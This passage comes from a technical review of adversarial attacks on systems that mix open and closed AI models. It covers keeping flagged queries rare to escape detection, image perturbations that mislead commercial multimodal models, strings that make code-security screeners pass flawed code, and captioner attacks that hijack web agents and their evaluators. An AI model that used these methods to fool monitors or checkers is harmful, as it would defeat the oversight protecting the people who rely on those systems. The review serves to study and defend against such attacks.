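| JPEG compression, quality 50 to 100 | 70 |
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

The last figure varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 543. An attacker makes these queries once and can then use the result for every later image. The targets were classifiers. Attacking a text reader followed by a language model might take more queries, but a clerk could probably send several times as many.

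The supplier can't send even 49 test images, so they have to build a perturbation that survives several likely processing steps. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) gives some reason to think this can work. Its attacks on face recognition transferred better across seven face detectors, with about the same distortion, when the perturbation was built using a simulation of the victim's image processing. But many published transfer results may be too optimistic for an attacker in this position. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier studies often fed the finished images straight into the victim model, and that attacks weakened once the model's normal resizing and cropping were restored.

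### Queries that raise an alarm

Counting queries treats them all as equally costly, which is reasonable for an attacker who pays a fixed fee per call. It's a poor measure when some queries attract attention. Debenedetti and colleagues studied filters that look for forbidden images, where a *flagged* query is one that the filter catches. They write the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

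where the two Qs are the numbers of all queries and of flagged queries, c₀ is the base cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of being caught, such as a suspended account. They tested five label-only attacks on an image classifier, treating the class that the attacker wanted to escape as the flagged one. The number of queries ranged from 328 to 9,731, depending on the attack and the kind of perturbation, and at least half were flagged in every case.

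An attack can reduce the flagged share by making more queries in total. Suppose the attacker wants to locate the decision boundary between two images to one part in a thousand. Halving the interval each time takes about ten queries, of which about five land on the flagged side. Moving in small steps from the safe side takes about 500 queries on average, and only the last one is flagged. The slow search is cheaper if

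$$500\,c_0 + c_{\text{flagged}} < 10\,c_0 + 5\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

which means that being caught has to cost more than about 120 times as much as an ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues used searches of this kind against a commercial filter for adult images. The number of flagged queries needed to reach the same perturbation size fell from 172 to 79, although the perturbations were noticeable.

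Salmani and colleagues object that ordinary queries also use up an attacker's resources. On the social network X, for example, an account can post up to 2,400 times a day and faces suspension after about five to ten violations. An ordinary attack, with half of its posts flagged, would get an account suspended after about 20 posts. A very cautious attack might make a million unflagged posts for every 100 flagged ones, and making that many in one day would take about 400 accounts. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) is more sceptical of such attacks, arguing that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

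In the invoice assistant, a flagged query is an invoice that someone finds odd enough to check again. The clerk may be able to explain away a few strange scans, but the supplier might get a phone call after the first one.

The company can't see tests on a replica, but the language model's provider could still notice them. The safeguards providers describe mostly cover dangerous subjects. TecAdmin, for instance, describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Content filters would probably not stop a thousand similar invoices, because they would look much like a bookkeeping firm testing its software. A provider that looked for repeated small variations might stop them, but many honest customers also test this way.

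### What the queries cost

The API bill for the invoice assistant depends on the length of each query. Assume that the instruction and the invoice text together take 1,500 tokens and that the answer takes 200. With prices per million tokens, the cost of one query is

$$\frac{1{,}500 \times \text{input price} + 200 \times \text{output price}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna, its small model, at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, and the mid-range GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. The most expensive widely available models in TecAdmin's November list, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, each cost $8 for input and $40 for output. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026), based on official rates from 10 November, has the same prices for Luna and Fable 5.2.

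| Language model in the replica | 1,000 queries | 100,000 queries | 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.25 | $25 | $250 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $5 | $500 | $5,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $20 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

Fu and colleagues calculated a cost of roughly $100 for a million calls to an image encoder, which is in the same range as the top row. Reasoning can raise the cost in the bottom row considerably, because providers usually charge for the tokens a model produces while reasoning. A thousand of these tokens per query would triple the cost of a million Fable 5.2 queries to $60,000. Batch processing halves the price of Fable 5.2 for customers who can wait for their answers.

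These figures will soon be out of date. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $1 and $6 and cut the price by 80% in July (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). A million invoice queries would have cost $2,700 before the cut and $540 after it, compared with $250 for GPT-6 Luna in November.

Rate limits slow the attacker only a little. OpenAI's lowest listed tier for GPT-6 Astra allows 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute. At 1,700 tokens per query, the attacker would reach the token limit first, at about 590 queries a minute. A thousand queries would take under two minutes, 100,000 about three hours, and a million a little over a day. On the highest tier, a million would take just over an hour.

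Querying the victim's own system is much slower. A clerk who submitted one scan a minute for eight hours a day would need two working days for 1,000 queries and about eight years for a million. A supplier who sent one invoice a week would need 19 years for 1,000.

An attack through the replica also needs relatively few paid queries, because only the tests of the language model go through the API. Trying 20 possible prompts takes 1,000 calls, which cost at most $20 in the table above. Money is therefore hardly an obstacle for the supplier. What the replica lacks and the few chances to try the result on the real product are much bigger obstacles.

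### Which attacks are open to whom

All of these forms of access assume that the software around the models works as intended. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary software and hardware flaws can give an attacker direct query access to a model deep inside a system. It distinguishes a remote attacker, who can only send queries or add files, from a privileged attacker, who controls some of the system's parts, and a hardware attacker, who can observe or disturb the machines the system runs on. Such a flaw could give a remote attacker component-level access even if every model in the system were closed.

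The table below excludes such flaws and covers only attackers who have identified the open component. As before, the clerk is a user and the supplier is a third party.

| Layout | Attacker | What they know | What they can query | Attack open to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open reader, then closed language model | User | The reader's weights and the product's replies | The whole product and a replica | Optimise the input offline, then correct it using the product's replies |
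| Open reader, then closed language model | Third party | The reader's weights | A replica only | Optimise the input offline and submit it once |
| Open embedding model selects text for a closed language model | User | The embedding model's weights and sometimes the selected passages | The whole product and a replica without the private documents | Search for questions that retrieve chosen passages |
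| Open embedding model selects text for a closed language model | Third party | The embedding model's weights, but not the other documents | A replica without the private documents | Plant a passage optimised for likely questions |
| Closed first step, then open model | User | The last model's weights, but not the input it receives | The whole product | Combine gradients from the last model with end-to-end queries |
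| Closed first step, then open model | Third party | The last model's weights | The last model only, unless they can rent the first step | Build an input that may survive the first step |
| Open router in front of several models | User | The router's weights | The whole product and the router offline | Compute requests that change which model answers |
| Open router in front of several models | Third party | The router's weights | The router offline | Change the choice of model, if the router reads the material they supply |

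## How well do attacks carry over when the attacker has no part of the system?

Suppose the company in the invoice example drops its open text reader and sends every scan to an API-only model that can handle images. The supplier now holds no part of the system, but can still build an attack on open surrogates and hope that it transfers. The success rate of such attacks is the baseline for what follows, because a copy of a component helps the attacker only if it works better than a few unrelated open models.

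Most of the evidence concerns images. Researchers usually send an altered picture to the model's API and ask for a description, so their results apply to the model alone, not to a finished product with its own prompt and processing steps.

### Building one image against several encoders

Early attacks of this kind had little success on commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on GPT-4o. One that used a single CLIP encoder as its surrogate succeeded 2% of the time, and the best of the four reached 42%. The failed perturbations looked much like uniform noise, and the target models often described the pictures as "blurry" or "abstract" instead of giving the description the attacker wanted.

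Their own method, M-Attack, starts with an ordinary picture x and a target picture that shows what the model should claim to see. Three public versions of CLIP serve as surrogates. The objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\Big(f_j\big(c(x+\delta)\big),\; f_j\big(c'(x_{\text{target}})\big)\Big)$$

where f₁ to f_m are the encoders, c and c′ cut random pieces out of the two pictures, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In words: change the pixels, within the limit ε, so that on average the encoders give pieces of the altered picture nearly the same vectors as pieces of the target picture.

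The random cutting matters most. At each of 300 steps, the method takes a random piece covering between half and all of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size and adjusts its pixels. Because the piece changes each time, the perturbation has to contain recognisable details of the target in many places. Most attacks failed when the researchers compared whole pictures instead.

Using several encoders also helps, but which ones matter most depends on the target. Removing the CLIP version ViT-g-14 cut success on GPT-4o from 95% to 66%. Removing ViT-B/32 cut it only to 91% on GPT-4o, but from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker who can't query the target has no way to tell which encoders matter most, so they would do best to include them all.

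### What "over 90%" counts

In tests on 100 images, the attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4.5, 95% against GPT-4o and 94% against o1, in line with the "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle. No pixel value changed by more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps, about the limit Wu and colleagues used. The attack succeeded somewhat less often against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (78%) and much less often against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (37%).

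To judge each attempt, the researchers had the target model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. Another language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as success. That is a low bar because, under the rating instructions, scores of 0.3 to 0.5 are for descriptions that share a general theme but are "not highly similar".

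Li, Zhao and colleagues also ran the attack on 1,000 images and published the results for stricter thresholds:

| Similarity needed | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

On the larger sample, the headline success rate for GPT-4o is 87%, but it drops to 61% if success requires a score of 0.5. A second measure in the same paper gives similar results. The researchers labelled each of the 100 target pictures with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords in 82% of cases, at least half in 54%, and all of them in 13%.

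The supplier needs the model to misread a specific number, and these tests don't measure that. The judge is instructed to ignore fine details, so two invoices that differ only in their totals would probably count as nearly identical. An attack that makes a model mistake a street for a cake might still fail to make it read 1,900 as 9,100.

Attacks also succeeded less often when the changes to the image were harder to see. When the limit was 8 brightness steps instead of 16, success at the 0.3 threshold fell to 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5. At 4 steps, it fell to 26%, 11% and 1%.

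### Results from 2026

Newer attacks use a wider range of surrogates. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds two models to CLIP: InternVL3-1B, a small open model that answers questions about pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. The method, MPCAttack, joins the vectors from all three models into one long vector, then alters the picture so that its vector moves closer to the target picture's and further from the original's. It runs on a single consumer graphics card.

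In a test with 1,000 images, the same pixel limit and a threshold of 0.5, MPCAttack succeeded on 88.0% of images with GPT-5, 78.9% with Gemini 2.0, 78.4% with GPT-4o and 8.2% with Claude 3.5. M-Attack succeeded on 67.6%, 49.2%, 57.6% and 3.5%, respectively. Untargeted attacks, which are usually easier, succeeded on 97.6% to 99.2% of images with the OpenAI and Google models and on 66.7% with Claude 3.5.

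On a second set of photographs, Flickr30K, targeted success fell sharply on the OpenAI and Google models, to between 13% and 25%, but rose from 8.2% to 15.5% on Claude 3.5. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that the low rates may be due to how they measured success. For Flickr30K they compared the model's single sentence with five captions written by people, and one sentence may miss much of what five captions mention. But a poor match with the captions should make *untargeted* success easier, since that only requires low similarity to the original picture's captions. Yet untargeted success also fell sharply on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-5, where it dropped from 99.2% to 54.5%. The attack therefore probably works less well against those models on the Flickr30K photographs, and success rates on one set of pictures don't reliably predict rates on another.

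Several groups have tested models released in 2026. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which accept images as well as text) introduces PRAF-Attack, which uses the same surrogates as MPCAttack. At the strict threshold of 0.8, it reports these success rates:

| Target | M-Attack | PRAF-Attack |
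|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2% | 30.7% |

M-Attack's 22.4% success rate on GPT-4o is within about a point of the figure its developers published for this threshold, so the two sets of tests seem comparable. If they are, M-Attack used to succeed more often on OpenAI's models than on Claude, and now succeeds more often on Claude. Its success rate rose from 1.7% on Claude 3.5 to 13.2% on Claude 4.7, while on OpenAI's models it fell from 22.4% to 2.1%.

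The most recent tests show the same pattern. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) improves M-Attack by smoothing out the very different gradients that successive cuts of the image produce. The new version, M-Attack-V2, raised the success rate from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra. It reached 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The reason for the reversal is unknown because outsiders can't see what the companies changed in their image processing. An attacker can therefore infer little about a closed model's resistance from how well its predecessor resisted last year.

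*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used 1,000 image pairs per target and reported an average success rate of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. MPCAttack averaged 45.2% on the same pairs. The new attack's mean description similarity was 0.54. M-Attack had almost the same mean on GPT-5, where 67.6% of its images passed the 0.5 threshold, so the two success criteria are probably about equally strict.

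Letting the model reason for longer doesn't seem to protect it. At a threshold of 0.9, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports attack success rates of 3.8% on GPT-5.4 and 3.3% on its "thinking" version, and 12.1% and 15.0% on the corresponding versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Li, Zhao and colleagues found the same with older models. Their plausible explanation is that the image encoder has already misread the picture by the time the model starts reasoning in text.

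A simpler attack can do fairly well when its goal is easier. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) uses one open surrogate, ALBEF, to alter both a picture and its accompanying text. The attacker then asks the target whether the two match. The attack succeeded about 72% of the time on the two small GPT-4.1 models, 35% on GPT-5-nano and 50% on GPT-5-mini.

### Strings optimised on open language models

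Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) report the clearest recent test of text attacks on API-only models in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*. They studied language models that companies use to screen code for security flaws. The attacker has flawed code and wants the model to classify it as harmless.

The researchers added strings of characters to places that don't affect how the program runs, such as comments and the names of variables. They used five kinds of placement and optimised one string for each on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. The objective was

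$$\max_{s} \; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \Big[\log p(\text{benign} \mid x_i, s) - \log p(\text{vulnerable} \mid x_i, s)\Big]$$

where x₁ to x₁₀ are ten flawed functions and s is the string. In words: find the string that, averaged over ten examples, most favours the answer "benign" over "vulnerable". Gradients guide the choice of which characters to replace. The researchers then used the five strings, unchanged, on 5,000 other functions and other models.

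Their headline figures, 44% to 99%, use a *union* measure, which counts a function as a success if at least one of its five altered versions fools the model. The measure excludes functions that the model missed even without an attack.

| Target | Flaws found before the attack | At least one of five versions works | Best single version | Average single version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 87.0% | 71.6% | 45.9% |
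| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 44.0% | 28.1% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 73.3% |

The 99% figure is for an open-weight model from the same family as the surrogate. The figures for the two API-only models range from 44% to 87%.

The union measure suits an attacker who can submit all five versions and see which one passes. The last two columns are more relevant to an attacker who gets only one attempt. Without knowing which version works best on GPT-4o, that attacker would succeed about 46% of the time, roughly half the union rate.

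The five versions also overlap in what they fool. If their successes were independent, with rates a₁ to a₅, the union rate would be

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{5} (1 - a_i)$$

which comes to 97% for GPT-4o and 66% for GPT-5-mini. The actual rates, 87% and 44%, are lower because some functions resist every version. Adding more versions of the same kind would therefore help the attacker less than the single rates suggest.

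GPT-5-mini's resistance may partly come from a tendency to flag functions too readily, since it also flagged 54% of the harmless ones. But that can't fully explain it, because CodeAstra, an open model built for this task, flagged 70% of harmless functions and the transferred strings still fooled it in 95% of cases by the union measure.

Optimisation clearly helps. In one placement, optimised strings succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% for random strings of the same length. But randomly renaming variables fooled the tested models in 7% to 30% of cases, and optimised names fooled GPT-5-mini only 10.6% of the time. The surrogate may therefore contribute little to some of the lower success rates on API-only models.

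### Why some attacks transfer and others don't

One explanation is that the image encoders inside different products have learned similar features. Li, Xu and colleagues removed each kind of surrogate from MPCAttack in turn, and removing CLIP weakened the attack most. They attribute this to CLIP's features closely matching those of the encoders in multimodal models. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2, another model trained to match pictures with text, also weakened the attack. This explanation is hard to check for closed models, because the main evidence that their encoders resemble CLIP is that attacks built on CLIP work on them.

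At least for images, including a model from the target's family helps an attack less than one might expect. MPCAttack includes InternVL3-1B, yet its gain over M-Attack was 21 points on the larger InternVL3-8B and 27 points on GLM-4.1V, which is from another family. Keeping a model's weights secret isn't much protection either. When transferred from other models, MPCAttack fooled GPT-5 88.0% of the time, but it fooled Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which anyone can download, only 32.5% of the time.

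Attacks often fail because they fit the surrogate too closely. In M-Attack's tests, the version that compared whole pictures brought the altered picture closest to the target picture, as measured by the three surrogate encoders, but had the lowest success on the commercial models. Optimised text has the same weakness. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that long strings meant to make models break their safety rules overfit the source model's parameters and lose much of their influence even on a larger version of that model.

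How well an attack carries over may also depend on which part of the surrogate it targets. M-Attack and MPCAttack target the vectors an encoder produces. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, target the behaviour of a complete multimodal model. To get higher marks from models that grade pictures, they optimised each picture until Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "Yes" to questions about whether the picture showed what it should. They also pushed the model's internal state towards its state for high-scoring pictures.

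| Model doing the grading | Rise in marks out of 100, under three grading prompts |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (the surrogate) | 11.2, 11.2 and 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (same family) | 4.6, 6.1 and 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.2, 0.7 and 0.02 |

In the last row, the attack changed GPT-5's marks by less than random noise alone changed the surrogate's (up to 0.8 points). A larger effect was possible, because GPT-5 gave the unaltered pictures between 79 and 84 marks. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' description of the attack as successful deception of a commercial model.

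The contrast with M-Attack is consistent with the idea that encoders are more alike than the language models attached to them. It doesn't prove this, because the judge attack also used only one surrogate and half the pixel limit, and it aimed to raise a score rather than change a description. A fair comparison would vary only which part of the model is attacked.

### How much a closer surrogate helps

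An attacker might get a closer surrogate through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If a developer trains an open model on a closed model's answers, the open model may pick up some of the closed model's weaknesses. None of the studies above tests this. It may be less likely for images, because text answers reveal only indirectly how the closed model's encoder represents a picture, and the transfer results suggest that transfer depends on the encoder. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same open model, one on the closed model's answers and one on other data, and comparing how well attacks built on each transfer to the closed model.

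Researchers have studied the size of the surrogate more. Sun and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by renaming variables, using surrogates of several sizes from the same model family. Strings optimised on the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions worked 6% to 7% of the time, and those from the 14-billion version worked 26.9% of the time. Against GPT-5-mini, switching from the 14-billion surrogate to the 32-billion one raised success only from 10.6% to 13.4%.

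In the same experiment, optimising the names directly on the target, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, instead of on a surrogate raised success from 26.9% to 92.6%. The attack and target were the same in both cases, and the surrogate was closely related to the target, so the 66-point gap comes from having the target's own parameters. The optimisation took about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

That gap doesn't always hold. On CodeAstra, optimising directly raised success with renamed variables from 4.7% to 85.4%, but lowered it for another placement from 42.6% to 16.6%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the search got stuck on a poor solution there, which the strings from the surrogate happened to avoid. An attacker who holds the real model can avoid this loss by testing both kinds of string on it offline and keeping whichever works better.

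## What changes when an open model reads images for a closed one?

An attack can be far more successful when the attacker has the target's parameters, as it was in the code-screening tests. In a mixed system, the attacker has only the open component's parameters, and the attack still depends on the closed model acting on that component's output. Wu and colleagues measured both steps in web agents, where an open captioner describes the pictures on a page and a closed language model decides what to do.

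### Attacks on 200 web tasks

The agents worked in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classified-ads site, a shopping site and a Reddit-style forum. At each step, the language model received a screenshot, some text from the page and, in most versions, a caption for each picture. It then chose an action, such as clicking a link.

Wu and colleagues started with tasks that an agent could already complete. For each task, they chose an image that the agent encountered along the way and wrote a goal for the attacker. Some goals only require the agent to believe something false, such as the wrong colour, price or mileage for an item. Others require an action, such as adding the attacker's item to the shopping cart or leaving a comment. A script checked the agent's answer or the final state of the site. Every run began on the page with the altered image, so the success rates apply only when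 the agent reaches that page.

The attacker changes one picture, by at most 16/256 per pixel value, so that the captioner outputs text the attacker chose, which doesn't have to resemble a caption. In one task, the output described a jet ski labelled $3,500 as the cheapest item on the page at $500, and included a claim that the labelled price was wrong. In others, the output was several sentences of instructions to the agent, matching the attacker's text word for word.

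The comparison tests used agents with no open component. In one version, GPT-4o wrote its own caption for each picture, and in another it had only the screenshot. The attacker then had to build the picture using four public CLIP models and hope that it would also work on GPT-4o. A further test let the attacker write text into their own listing.

| What GPT-4o receives | What the attacker does | Attack success rate |
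|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and captions from an open captioner | Optimises the picture on that captioner | 31% |
| Screenshot and captions that GPT-4o wrote | Optimises the picture on CLIP | 19% |
| Screenshot without captions | Optimises the picture on CLIP | 10% |
| Screenshot and the text of the listing | Writes the text directly | 40% |

The open captioner therefore gave the attacker 12 points more than a closed captioner and 21 points more than no captioner. If each rate covers all 200 tasks, the standard error of the 12-point difference is about

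$$\sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{200} + \frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{200}} \approx 0.043$$

or 4.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 9-point gap between the captioner attack and injected text is less certain, at 1.9 standard errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that an open captioner makes control of a picture about as dangerous as control of text, and the figures roughly support that.

The comparison also depends on how good the transfer attack is. This one maximised

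$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \Big[\cos\big(E_i(x+\delta),\, T_i(z)\big) - \cos\big(E_i(x+\delta),\, T_i(z^-)\big)\Big]$$

where E_i and T_i are the image and text encoders of the i-th CLIP model, z is the description that the attacker wants, and z⁻ describes what the picture really shows. In words: move the picture's vector towards the false description and away from the true one, on all four models at once. In a separate test, 71% of the pictures made GPT-4V, GPT-4o's predecessor for images, write the intended caption. Without the true description in the objective, the figure was 46%, and the best single CLIP model reached only 31%.

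The 10% result without captions is low partly because the altered picture fills so little of the screenshot. The researchers tested this by placing four pictures on a blank background and asking the model which one matched the attacker's description. When the altered picture was 128 pixels wide in a 2,048-pixel image, the attack succeeded 29% of the time. At 256 pixels in a 512-pixel image, it succeeded 55% of the time. Adding text that described the original picture cut these rates to 13% and 38%. A scanned invoice fills the whole image, so the 10% figure probably understates how well a transfer attack would work if the supplier's scan went straight to a closed model.

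### From a false caption to a false action

Wu and colleagues draw each agent as a graph, in which the nodes are components and each edge stands for what one component passes to the next. They define the weight of an edge e as

$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\big[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\big]$$

where c is the content on the edge, p_e is the distribution of that content over the runs, and AdvIn(c) is 1 if following c perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal and 0 if it would not. In words: the weight is the share of runs in which this content would be enough for the attack if every later component went along with it. It is therefore the highest success rate that the content could cause downstream, as long as the attacker doesn't also mislead a later component directly. If 80% of captions carry the attacker's text and the language model follows half of them, the edge into the language model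 has a weight of 0.8 and the edge out of it has a weight of 0.4.

In the tests, 92% of the open captioner's captions carried the attacker's text, compared with 38% of those that GPT-4o wrote. The invoice example split an attack's success into p, the chance that the reader produces the false text, and q, the chance that the language model then acts on it. Dividing the final success rates by p gives

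$$q_{\text{open captioner}} = \frac{0.31}{0.92} \approx 0.34 \qquad q_{\text{own captions}} = \frac{0.19}{0.38} = 0.50$$

About a third of the open model's false captions led to a successful attack, compared with about half of GPT-4o's. Access to the captioner's parameters gave attackers 2.4 times as many false captions, but only 1.6 times as many successful attacks.

These shares can't serve as constants for predicting how another system would fare, partly because they depend heavily on the language model. When GPT-4V replaced GPT-4o, the captioner attack succeeded in 67% of runs. The captioner works on the picture alone, so the 92% should hold whichever language model reads the caption, which makes q for GPT-4V 0.67/0.92, or about 0.73. Wu and colleagues' best guess for the difference is that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give its user's instructions priority over text it finds elsewhere, a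 method known as *instruction hierarchy*.

The attack on the captioner can make it output a full set of instructions, while the CLIP attack mostly produces short descriptions such as "a red chair". GPT-4o may resist an odd instruction more often than a plausible description.

Some tasks are also easier to attack than others, which can change q even if the language model treats every caption the same way. Suppose GPT-4o acts on a false caption 60% of the time in 40 tasks and 15% of the time in the other 60. An attack that falsifies every caption succeeds in 24 + 9 = 33 of the 100 tasks, so q is 0.33. An attack that falsifies captions only in the 40 easier tasks succeeds in 24 of them, so q is 0.60. The CLIP attack falsified far fewer captions, and those may well have belonged to easier tasks.

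GPT-4o receives the screenshot as well as the captions, so a picture optimised on CLIP can mislead it through both. Some of the 19% may therefore have come through the screenshot rather than the caption. A picture optimised on the captioner probably still looks normal to GPT-4o, which can detect that the caption is wrong. The language model in the simple invoice assistant can't compare the caption with the picture, so its q for a plausible false total could be higher than 0.34, although no one has measured it.

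### Adding a model that checks the result

Some agents include an *evaluator*, a model that reviews everything the agent did and judges whether it achieved the user's goal. If the evaluator rejects the attempt, it writes a comment on what went wrong, and the agent tries again. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the agent and the evaluator, with captions from the open captioner, and allowed two attempts.

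An evaluator with correct captions reduced the attack's success rate from 31% to 25%. It accepted successful first attempts in 18% of runs, down from the 31% in which they occurred, and second attempts added 7 percentage points. When the evaluator also received the false caption, the success rate rose to 36%. It accepted successful first attempts in 21% of runs and sometimes rejected good attempts at the user's task, with comments that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal. Even when only the evaluator received the false caption, the attack succeeded in 8% of runs.

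Agents that use *tree search* gave similar results. In these agents, the language model proposes several actions, and a model called the *value function* chooses among them by scoring how promising each one is. When the value function received correct captions, the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 26%. When both the language model and the value function received false captions, it rose to 38%. Attacking only the value function again gave 8%.

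With 200 tasks, changes of 5 to 7 points from the original 31% could easily be due to chance, since their standard errors are 4 to 5 points. The difference between a clean and a misled checker is more reliable, at 11 points for the evaluator and 12 for the value function.

The misled case is also more likely in practice. The researchers simulated a clean evaluator by giving it correct captions, but a product that uses one captioner throughout would send the same false caption to both models. If a second model in the invoice assistant checked the payment using the reader's text, it would find the same wrong total. To catch the error, it would need information that the supplier can't alter, such as the purchase order.

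### Defences against false captions

Wu and colleagues warned GPT-4o in two different prompts, and neither reduced the success of the captioner attack. The first told the model to rely on the pictures when they disagreed with their descriptions and to ignore instructions that it found on the page. A stricter version told it to stop as soon as it noticed either problem.

When GPT-4o paraphrased the untrusted text first, the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 27.5%, a drop of seven tasks out of 200. Paraphrasing may weaken wording meant to distract a model, but an accurate paraphrase still repeats a false price.

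Separate captioning worked much better. GPT-4o received each picture by itself and wrote its own caption, which replaced the existing text if the two disagreed. The captioner attack then almost never succeeded. Separate captioning requires one extra call per picture, and 70% of the web pages in the tests had more than ten pictures. An invoice assistant would need only one extra call per scanned page, so the extra calls would matter much less.

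With this check, the attacker has to make the closed model itself write false captions. Wu and colleagues put the upper limit on their CLIP attack's success rate at 38%, the share of GPT-4o's captions it falsified. Results from the agent that wrote its own captions suggest a rate closer to 19%. Both figures are for a transfer attack from 2024, and newer methods such as MPCAttack are considerably better at changing how closed models describe images. The check removes the attacker's advantage from having the captioner's weights, but the product is still as exposed as any other closed model that accepts images.

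### Evidence from newer agents

These tests used old closed models: GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus, a preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Later studies of web agents address parts of the same problem, but none of those discussed below repeats the captioner attack on a current closed model.

*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) has the most similar layout. Its agents use OmniParser V2, the open screen parser, to label the items on a page and describe them in words for models including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. But the CLIP attack, which it borrows from Wu and colleagues as a baseline, doesn't use the parser's parameters. Its agents choose among eight items, so an attacker's item would win 12.5% of the time by chance.

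Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, retested earlier image attacks, including the one by Wu and colleagues, and counted an attempt as successful only if the browser carried out the attacker's action. None had an average success rate above 17.4%. One reason is that an agent usually refers to items by number, as in "click 21", and the numbers change when the site rearranges the page. An attack that always aims for "click 21" may then select someone else's product.

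Their own method, WebMirage, optimises the picture over many rearranged versions of the page, so that the agent picks the attacker's item whatever its number. The optimisation focuses on the part of the model's reply that the agent's code turns into a browser command. WebMirage's success rate averaged 91.9% across 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test environment, with six different models. The attackers had the agent's code and its open-weight model, so this result is for a fully open agent.

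The 17.4% figure doesn't contradict the earlier 31%, because the agents and the measure of success differ. Rearranging the page should also matter less for an attack on a captioner, because the captioner receives each picture separately and should produce the same false text wherever the picture appears. The language model's response to that text could still depend on the other items on the page, so rearrangement would affect q more than p.

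*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that injected instructions still work on some newer agents. The benchmark places visible, harmless-looking instructions on pages modelled on ten real websites and refines them using feedback from the defence being tested. Current defences remained vulnerable, and attacks that succeeded on one agent also worked on others without changes. The benchmark doesn't test pixel changes, but its results suggest that q is still well above zero for many agents.

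In a new test of the captioner attack, p would probably be almost unchanged, because the attacker can optimise on whichever open captioner the product uses. The value of q for current closed models is uncertain, as is the success rate of current transfer attacks on the same tasks. If q has fallen while transfer attacks have improved, the 12-point advantage from having a copy of the captioner may have shrunk or disappeared.

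### When the closed model contains an open image encoder

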